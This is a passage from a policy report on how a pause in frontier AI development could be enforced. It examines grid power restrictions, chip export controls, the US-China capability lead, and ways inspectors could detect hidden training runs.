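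Data centers still used more electricity every year. According to Ireland's statistics office, they accounted for 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024. Developers with existing contracts kept adding servers until they used the capacity they had reserved. Others asked to connect to the gas network and generate their own power. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets data centers connect to the electricity grid if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

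The restrictions were meant to protect the grid, so rising demand doesn't mean they failed. But the delay matters for an AI pause, because a freeze on new connections doesn't affect capacity that sites have already reserved, and three years of growth is many times longer than a training run. A government could shorten the delay by also capping existing sites at the power they use on the day of the freeze.

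### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China went further in 2021 and cut power to Bitcoin mining computers that were already running. These specialized machines compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had about 46 percent of the world's computing power used to mine Bitcoin in April 2021.

On May 21, a committee of China's central government called for a crackdown. Provinces carried it out largely by cutting off miners' electricity. On June 18, officials in Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, listed 26 mining projects and told power companies to cut them off by June 20 and to search for other miners among their customers. In September, the central government banned new mining projects nationwide and ordered local authorities to phase out existing ones.

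The bitcoin network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from public data, fell by about half between mid-May and early July. China had a little less than half of that power before the drop, so nearly all Chinese miners seem to have switched off at first.

Many miners resumed work in China after the ban. Cambridge's estimate of China's share of the world's mining was zero in July and August 2021, then 22 percent in September, which implies that about two-fifths of China's earlier mining power was running. Miners couldn't have rebuilt so much in a month, so the Cambridge researchers suspected that some had been operating for longer and hiding their location through foreign internet connections. Some miners stayed small or used rural hydropower stations that weren't connected to the main grid. The ban has never fully worked, and in late 2025 Reuters cited an estimate that China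 had about 14 percent of the world's mining.

Much of the remaining activity moved abroad. The American share of worldwide mining rose from 17 percent in April 2021 to 38 percent in January 2022, although some of that growth came from new machines. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled by August 2021, which strained its grid so badly that the national grid company cut miners off in January 2022. Worldwide mining power was back at its earlier peak by December 2021, less than seven months after the crackdown began.

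China's ban on cryptocurrency mining largely suppressed mining inside the country for a few months and partly suppressed it for years, but it had little lasting effect on the world total. China also had advantages that an American government would lack. State-owned companies run almost all of its grid, and miners had little chance of stopping the order in court.

### How AI training differs from mining

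Frontier training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work almost independently of each other, so a miner can spread a few hundred of them around a village and need only an ordinary internet connection, while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. There are also few frontier companies, and utilities know the addresses of their largest customers.

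Moving AI hardware would take longer than moving cryptocurrency mining machines, which miners packed into shipping containers and restarted in simple sheds. AI chips need liquid cooling, fast networks and hundreds of megawatts in one place, which few countries can supply within a year, and an American company may need an export license to send the chips abroad. But a company can transfer the model itself in minutes, so one that already has a large site in another country could resume development there.

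Cutting off power to a cryptocurrency mining farm harms hardly anyone except the miner, but an AI data center may also be serving hospitals and banks, and officials would then face pressure to reconnect it. They could ask the company to move those services first. They could also leave the site enough power to run them, but would then need inspectors to check how the company used that power.

AI developers can also pay much more for electricity than cryptocurrency miners can. In November 2021 China encouraged provinces to charge its remaining miners punitive rates, which could make mining unprofitable because electricity is its largest running cost. To stop frontier training, a government would probably have to cut off the power instead.

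### Leaving the grid

A developer can escape some of this control by generating its own power "behind the meter", on its side of the connection to the grid. If it doesn't connect to the grid at all, it also avoids the interconnection queue. Kern describes a gas-fired plant that the oil company Chevron plans in West Texas to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts for 20 years, starting in 2028. The plant could proceed during Abbott's freeze because it didn't need a grid connection. The bank RBC counts about 38 gigawatts of such gas projects announced in Texas, but several of the largest have no customers yet.

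A site with its own gas plant still depends on the state for an air permit, but enforcement can be slow. xAI began running gas turbines at Colossus in 2024, and the local health department did not issue a permit for 15 of them until July 2025. The company argued that the turbines were temporary and didn't need a permit. A government that wanted to delay a training run would have to inspect and act faster.

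A 300 MW gas plant burns about 55 million cubic feet of gas a day, too much to truck in or store for long, so it needs a pipeline, which officials could order closed if the law allowed it. West Texas is attractive for these plants because gas is plentiful there and the pipelines out of the region are full, which keeps local prices low. At the main trading hub, prices were below zero on 118 of the first 131 trading days of 2026. The supply of turbines limits new plants more than the supply of gas does, since the leading manufacturers have sold most of their production for several years ahead.

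Most developers would still like a grid connection, because turbines break down and need maintenance. A site that leaves the grid entirely has to buy spare turbines. Sites that use both grid power and their own turbines remain partly under the grid operator's control, but cutting their grid supply might only reduce their computing.

### Programs that speed up power for data centers

Federal policy has so far promoted AI development instead. FERC said its June orders advanced Wright's goal of "speed to power" in the global AI race. In January 2026 it approved a faster process for large users at the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, according to T&D World's *FERC Targets June 2026 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding* (2026). The Energy Department has also lent $1 billion to help restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose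 output Microsoft has agreed to buy. In April, Wright's emergency orders were keeping about 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity open, though that electricity goes to all grid users.

Some of these programs will take years to add capacity. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants in a single 12-month process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that the first applications would open in late November 2027, so the first studies wouldn't finish until about the end of 2028. A pause that began in 2027 could end before then.

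Sites that get a faster grid connection must often agree to switch off under certain conditions. PJM would connect some sites sooner if they agreed to curtail their use under certain conditions and showed they could do so within five minutes of an instruction. A site that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. The Southwest Power Pool proposes a service that would cut a site's power to zero whenever the local electricity price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour.

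Training tolerates power cuts under such contracts better than running a chatbot does, because no user is waiting for an answer and the developer can resume from the last saved copy of the model. But idle chips are expensive, so developers would probably install batteries or generators to keep working through the cuts. If regulators wanted these contracts to support a pause, they would have to require the site to stop computing when told, not just to stop drawing power from the grid.

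## Export controls on chips

The United States can't cut off electricity to developers in China, so it relies mainly on export controls to slow foreign developers. These limit the chips the developers can buy and the machines their suppliers can use to make chips. The controls cover transfers to foreign countries and foreign people, so an American company needs no export license to train a model at home. The controls matter for a pause because of Bessent's objection that China won't stop. If the controls slow Chinese developers, American companies can pause for longer before losing their lead.

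### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a license and for which destinations. For AI chips it uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

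Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. This exceeds the main threshold of 4,800, so Nvidia needs a license to sell an H100 to a company in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may consider applications case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses nearly all of them.

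The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC uses American machines and software, so even in Taiwan it needs an American license to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip stays subject to American export controls even after someone builds it into a foreign server.

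After a sale, BIS can send officials to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. But it has only about a dozen officers stationed abroad, and in China they need the commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a site. BIS therefore depends heavily on sellers to vet their customers. A seller that breaks the rules can face a civil fine of twice the value of the sale, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

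BIS can also act quickly. It can impose a license requirement on one company by private letter, and Congress exempted its decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face. A new AI licensing agency would probably have neither advantage.

### The suppliers behind the controls

The controls work because few companies can make advanced AI chips or the parts and machines they require. Nvidia designs most of the chips and TSMC manufactures them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. American and Japanese companies supply most of the other essential machines.

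If Washington acted alone, Chinese chipmakers could buy more of their equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries began restricting more equipment exports in 2023, and that October BIS widened its own list of controlled equipment, apparently to match them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. By then China already had many of ASML's older machines. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used such machines to make an advanced phone chip for Huawei in 2023, though at a higher cost than TSMC. Allied governments may also grow reluctant to block their own companies' sales if Washington lets Nvidia sell finished chips to China.

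### Foreign staff and model weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, out of service. Anthropic had released it on a Tuesday. That Friday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to the model. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter also covered a related model, Mythos 5, and required a license before Anthropic shared either one with any foreign national anywhere in the world. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

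Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that even the company's foreign employees could not use them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after reviewing Fable with the company for two weeks.

This is the closest the federal government has come to halting frontier AI work by order, and it took a day. But the letter restricted access by foreigners, not training, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept building the next model. Officials could make research very difficult for every frontier company by sending them all similar letters that covered training methods as well as finished models. They could just as easily send one only to a company that had annoyed them.

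In November 2026, BIS formally repealed the Biden administration's unenforced rule on model weights, but the June letter shows that the agency can restrict a particular model without a general rule.

### Foreign cloud customers

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't import H100s could rent them in other countries. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a leading customer of several cloud companies.

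A rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026, restricts such rentals. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the realistic speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, 750 H100s would need

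5 × 10^26 / (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^9 seconds, or about 53 years,

to complete a training run like Grok 4's. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site without a license.

Two data centers that share work count as one. The rule also applies if a middleman rents the chips and trains a model for the Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a license. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. It couldn't easily combine those chips for one large training run, but it could use them for smaller experiments or to serve customers.

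The November rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American developer that wanted to escape a pause at home could therefore ship chips to its own data center in Malaysia. A president who supported the pause could close this route by ending the exemption.

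### Changes from October 2022 to December 2026

The first controls, issued on October 7, 2022, covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the restricted chips they replaced but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

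In October 2023 BIS dropped its communication-speed test and introduced a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area. This prevented companies from staying under the limit by wiring together many small chips. BIS also extended its licensing rules to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through them, according to Mondaq. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it is poor at training and good at inference. The distinction between training and inference has since weakened, because training by reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference.

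The Biden administration's last major change was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide. The rule put 18 close allies in the top tier and limited how many chips many other countries could import, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

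President Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. His administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In August he announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200. BIS adopted case-by-case review the next month, on conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For instance, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity the seller shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff when they arrived.

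The Commerce Department approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after Beijing discouraged the purchases, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November 2026. The H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so these chips could fill three sites the size of the one in our electricity calculation.

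On November 17, the day after BIS released its rule on rented chips, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but it gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the previous quarter.

Congress has tried to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales. In December 2025 six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that the act would make BIS reject, for at least 30 months, applications for any chip more powerful than those already permitted. At the time, Congress planned to drop separate chip limits from the annual defense bill, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied successfully against them. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony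 Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she told a hearing on December 3, 2026, that senators were working to pass such measures by the end of the year.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing

IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This is the most direct evidence that the controls work, although American companies also spend far more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

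China's chip production is large as a share of its home market but small compared with Nvidia's. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from about two-thirds the year before, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). An analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper and reported by The Decoder puts Huawei's total computing output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These estimates are compatible because Chinese suppliers are gaining share in a market that Washington and Beijing have partly closed to Nvidia. For a pause in the next year or two, the comparison with Nvidia matters more.

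Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are about four times that central estimate, so a decision to allow legal sales can supply more chips than a year of smuggling.

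The controls also affect the supply of chips in the United States. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Nvidia replied that its backlog of orders would keep its total revenue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If so, the chips that Chinese companies can't use will go to other customers, many of them American. Without limits at home, the controls would add to the hardware overhang during an American pause.

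### How long a lead lasts

During a pause, the American lead lasts L / r months, where L is the lead in months when the pause begins and r is the pace of Chinese developers during the pause, as a fraction of the frontier's normal pace. If Chinese developers trail by 6 months and keep up the frontier's normal pace, a 6-month pause erases the lead. If export controls halve their pace, the lead lasts 12 months.

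| Starting gap | Lead lasts, at normal pace | Lead lasts, at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as in the example | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months, Epoch AI's average | 7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months, counting unreleased American models | 9 months | 18 months |
| 13.5 months, if China could not copy American work | 13.5 months | 27 months |

The estimates in the last three rows come from ChinaTalk. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds two months to account for models that American companies have not yet released. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not benefit from American progress. They benefit partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They also reuse methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data that has become cheaper.

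A pause would gradually remove this help. Chinese labs could keep copying the best released American models until they caught up, but would then have to make further progress on their own. With their current chip supply, they would therefore probably need 9 to 13.5 months to pass a frozen American frontier. American companies could lengthen that time by keeping their newest models private, since nobody can distill a model without access to its outputs.

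Halving the pace of Chinese developers is much harder than halving their compute. If 16 times as much compute (four doublings) is worth about 13 months, as IFP estimates, each doubling is worth a little over 3 months. Taking away half of China's chips would therefore set its developers back only once, by about 3 months. To halve their pace, controls would have to keep slowing the growth of their compute. The present gap already includes the effect of existing controls, so the right-hand column requires tighter ones. The limit on rented chips is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

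The same arithmetic suggests that pacing would reduce the United States' lead by less than people might expect. A company that followed Larsen and Dean's plan might cut the share of its compute used for capabilities from 64 percent to 15 percent. That is a little more than two halvings and would set the company back about 7 months, so a 9-month lead could shrink to about 2 months.

These estimates treat AI capability as a single quantity. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's essay, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, and for how long. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones, and have copied them most, in agentic coding, which means carrying out long programming tasks. Automated AI research consists largely of programming, so the lead may be shortest in the area where preserving it matters most to a pause. Copying may become harder,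 though. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

### Amodei's case and Huang's

Amodei calls for both pacing and tighter export controls in the same essay. He wants the government to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling and rented computing. He also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He has told ChinaTalk that supporting controls and fearing a race "aren't really opposed", because he particularly worries about a race between equally matched countries. With a large lead, the American side could use some of it to work on safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips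 and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Huang argues that a complete ban would encourage China to build up its own chip industry and strengthen Chinese companies that will later compete with Nvidia abroad. He says selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. In December, he told lawmakers that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He also accepts that sales need national security limits.

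Nvidia and Anthropic would each profit from the policy their chief executive recommends. Nvidia wants to sell to a Chinese market that Huang has valued at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Beijing kept pushing companies towards domestic chips even after Washington had approved H200 sales, which weakens Huang's argument. China was also subsidizing its chip industry on a large scale years before the 2022 controls. But the controls have guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Amodei's claim that American sales would help those chipmakers is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's reluctance to allow the sales.

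The disagreement is partly about how long a pause would last. Huawei's output is too small to replace Nvidia's within one or two years, so strict controls would probably help a pause of that length. A ten-year pause would give China time to build a supply chain that neither the United States nor the Netherlands could restrict. An international agreement would then be harder to enforce, because it could no longer rely on a few suppliers that the United States and its allies control.

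Huang's testimony also raised doubts about how well Nvidia vets its customers. Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer under investigation for smuggling chips to China, and about his relationship with one of its former executives. In November 2025 he had said publicly that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips. But Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said he couldn't recall when he learned of this, and maintained that his earlier statements were truthful. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast compared Nvidia's internal checks to those of a maker of video game chips. If he is right, the government has been relying on a company that took enforcement too lightly.

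### Rare earths and the talks with China

China can retaliate with its own export controls. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and precision machinery. In October 2025 it imposed sweeping controls on them, soon after BIS had issued the Affiliates Rule. That rule automatically extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). At the end of the month Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

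The two leaders have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China has also threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that American data centers also rely on many Chinese components. China could therefore slow the growth of American computing whether or not the U.S. government wanted a pause. Existing chips would keep running, as they would under a building moratorium.

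The 2025 truce shows that the United States and China can trade one export control for another, but neither has yet offered to trade one for limits on AI. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the United States had taken all national security export controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. In November, Trump and Xi pledged greater cooperation on AI on the day the rule on rented chips took effect. Neither government has announced a commitment to limit training.

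The controls may make such a commitment harder to reach. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay within two days. From Beijing's point of view, he was proposing that both countries slow down while the United States kept its advantage. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. A government that expected to stay behind permanently would have little reason to accept a pause. But Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue less than two weeks after criticizing the essay, so its hostility to the controls doesn't rule out talks.

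Washington could offer to relax the controls if China accepted limits that inspectors could check. But delivered chips are hard to take back, and would help China race if the agreement failed. Rented computing would be a safer offer, because the owner of a data center in a third country can cut off a customer. The November rule already lets BIS license such rentals case by case. Either offer would become less attractive as China's own chips improved, and Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it already values independence highly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News in November he might allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. He did not suggest asking for limits on AI in return.

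### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of chip controls often compare them to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that export controls could create "a kind of international nonproliferation regime to a degree".

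Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Export controls on uranium, reactors and related equipment support the treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but even now there are only nine.

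India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has long objected that it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. China could make a stronger version of this complaint about chip controls, since they deny it technology without promising anything in return. An American pause would give China something in return, because the leading country would also be restraining itself.

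Chips are harder to control than nuclear material. Factories make millions of them a year, and the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. Weapons-grade nuclear material has far fewer civilian uses.

The two strongest nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, limited their own arsenals largely outside the treaty, through separate agreements. The first was SALT I in 1972, which limited both sides' missiles and relied on satellites to check compliance. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and neither side could hope to deny the other the technology. If a pause between the United States and China follows that pattern, China may be least willing to sign while export controls preserve a large American lead.

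## Detecting a breach of a pause

The Soviet Union signed both SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and the Soviet Union broadly kept to SALT I's limits on them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and Britain also signed that April, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff, and Western governments had little firm evidence of its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

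An AI pause has the same weakness, because a penalty deters only companies that expect to get caught. In the earlier game between two companies, cutting the chance of detection from one in four to one in forty would raise the minimum effective fine from 8 to 80. Detection also has to be fast, because the 72-day training run in our electricity example could start and finish between two quarterly inspections.

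### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it can show | Can it tell training from inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | No |
| Site inspections | How many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running | Usually, if inspectors can check logs and network traffic |
| Power use | That a site has a large, steady load | Not from bills; sometimes from second-by-second readings |
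| Embedded evaluators | What a company is running, and why | Yes, for the work they are allowed to see |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Yes, if they worked on or near the run |
| Intelligence | Sites and purchases that nobody declared | Not from satellite images; sometimes from informants or intercepted messages |

A government can use sales records to decide whom to visit, but the buyer may have moved or resold the chips since the sale. Chips are especially hard to trace in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Chinese buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits.

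Once inspectors are inside a data center, they can look for physical differences between training and inference. During large training runs, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in unison, so network traffic inside the building is heavy and power use can jump up and down within seconds. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. Inference involves more traffic with customers, and demand follows their daily schedules. These signs can mislead, because many operators use batteries to smooth out power swings for ordinary engineering reasons. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to tell apart from inference, since it uses so much inference itself.

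Inspectors can ask the operator to declare what its chips did and then check a sample of the declared work. For a training run, they take two copies of the model saved at different points, rerun the training from the earlier copy on their own chips, and see whether the result nearly matches the later one. If the declared work accounts for only part of the time the chips were busy, the operator has to explain the rest.

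### Embedded evaluators, informants and spies

Embedded evaluators can see a project's purpose, which inspectors measuring traffic can only guess at. They might read the research plan for an experiment that a company labeled as safety work, or ask the engineers why it needed so many chips. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

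Evaluators can't inspect a site they don't know about or a company that hasn't let them in. They also need permission to tell the company's rivals or the government about a forbidden run, which a confidentiality agreement may prevent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids these problems by stationing its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They report to the agency, which moves them periodically so that they don't get too close to the plant's staff.

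Whistleblowers can expose work that a company hides even from its evaluators. A frontier training run involves many people, any of whom may object to it. California's AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But an employee who revealed a breach of a private pause might be reporting something legal, and could be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Intelligence agencies can look for breaches in countries that refuse inspections, but publishing their evidence may expose its source. After the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, other governments may want to see the evidence before they punish anyone.

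### How to Catch a GPU

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three problems:

1. Preventing escape: chips at monitored sites must not do forbidden work.
2. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: newly made chips must all go to monitored sites.
3. Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors must find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

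Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known sites and tracking new chips to be solvable problems, at least technically. If inspectors can't be sure what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut off. If governments can't track new chips, they can halt production, because only a few factories make them. Finding hidden chips gets harder as the number needed for a violation shrinks, so Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be and still be found.

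Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center becomes detectable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning enough chips of any kind to do the work of 10,000 H100s. Such a site draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The estimate rests on one analysis of satellite images, in which a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

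In a comparison of eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, seven include on-site inspectors, but two have no measure for finding hidden sites. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and monitors any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can't find clusters nearly that small, so the coalition would depend heavily on sales records and informants to find the smaller ones.

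### Which tools exist

Inspectors can use some of these tools now, while others need years of work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sorts the possible measures into six groups and grades each measure by how ready the technology is. The groups are locating chips, controlling their manufacture, monitoring computation, monitoring developers in other ways, limiting the spread of models, and overseeing research.

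Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, protecting whistleblowers and spying all get the top grade for technical readiness, meaning no technical obstacle remains. In-house auditors and chips that can only do inference get the middle grade because they need significant work. Measures with no working prototype, such as building location tracking into chips or using AI systems as auditors, get the lowest grade. The grades are the researchers' preliminary estimates and don't measure political difficulty. Inspecting data centers, for example, is technically possible now, but companies and rival governments would have to let inspectors in.

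Most of the plans for a halt that have been assessed depend on some of the least developed tools. Staff at the AI companies seem to agree that much is missing. They wrote in an open letter in July 2026 that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### How a compute limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C today will take C / r^t after t years. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, two years of threefold and sixfold progress give

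10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and 10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to finish such a run in six months at the realistic speed used earlier.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 16,000 |
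| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,800 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 440 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4 |

At first, this violator needs a site that satellites can probably find. Two years later, even with the slowest progress in Barnett's range, a site well below the 10,000-chip limit is enough. Inspectors would also have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one team can inspect 50 sites a year, checking every site above 10 megawatts annually would take at most 27 teams, while checking every site above 0.1 megawatts could take 600.

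The legal limit would have to fall too. Suppose a government banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP and never lowered the limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a company could legally train a model that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP today.

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how long a pause stays enforceable. Let N be the number of chips a violator needs today to pass the frontier within six months, and M the largest number it could hide. The pause is enforceable for

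t = ln(N / M) / ln r years.

If N is 300,000 H100s and M is 10,000, the pause is enforceable for about 3.1 years at threefold annual progress and 1.9 years at sixfold. If a skilled violator could hide 100,000 chips, those times fall to one year at threefold progress and about seven months at sixfold.

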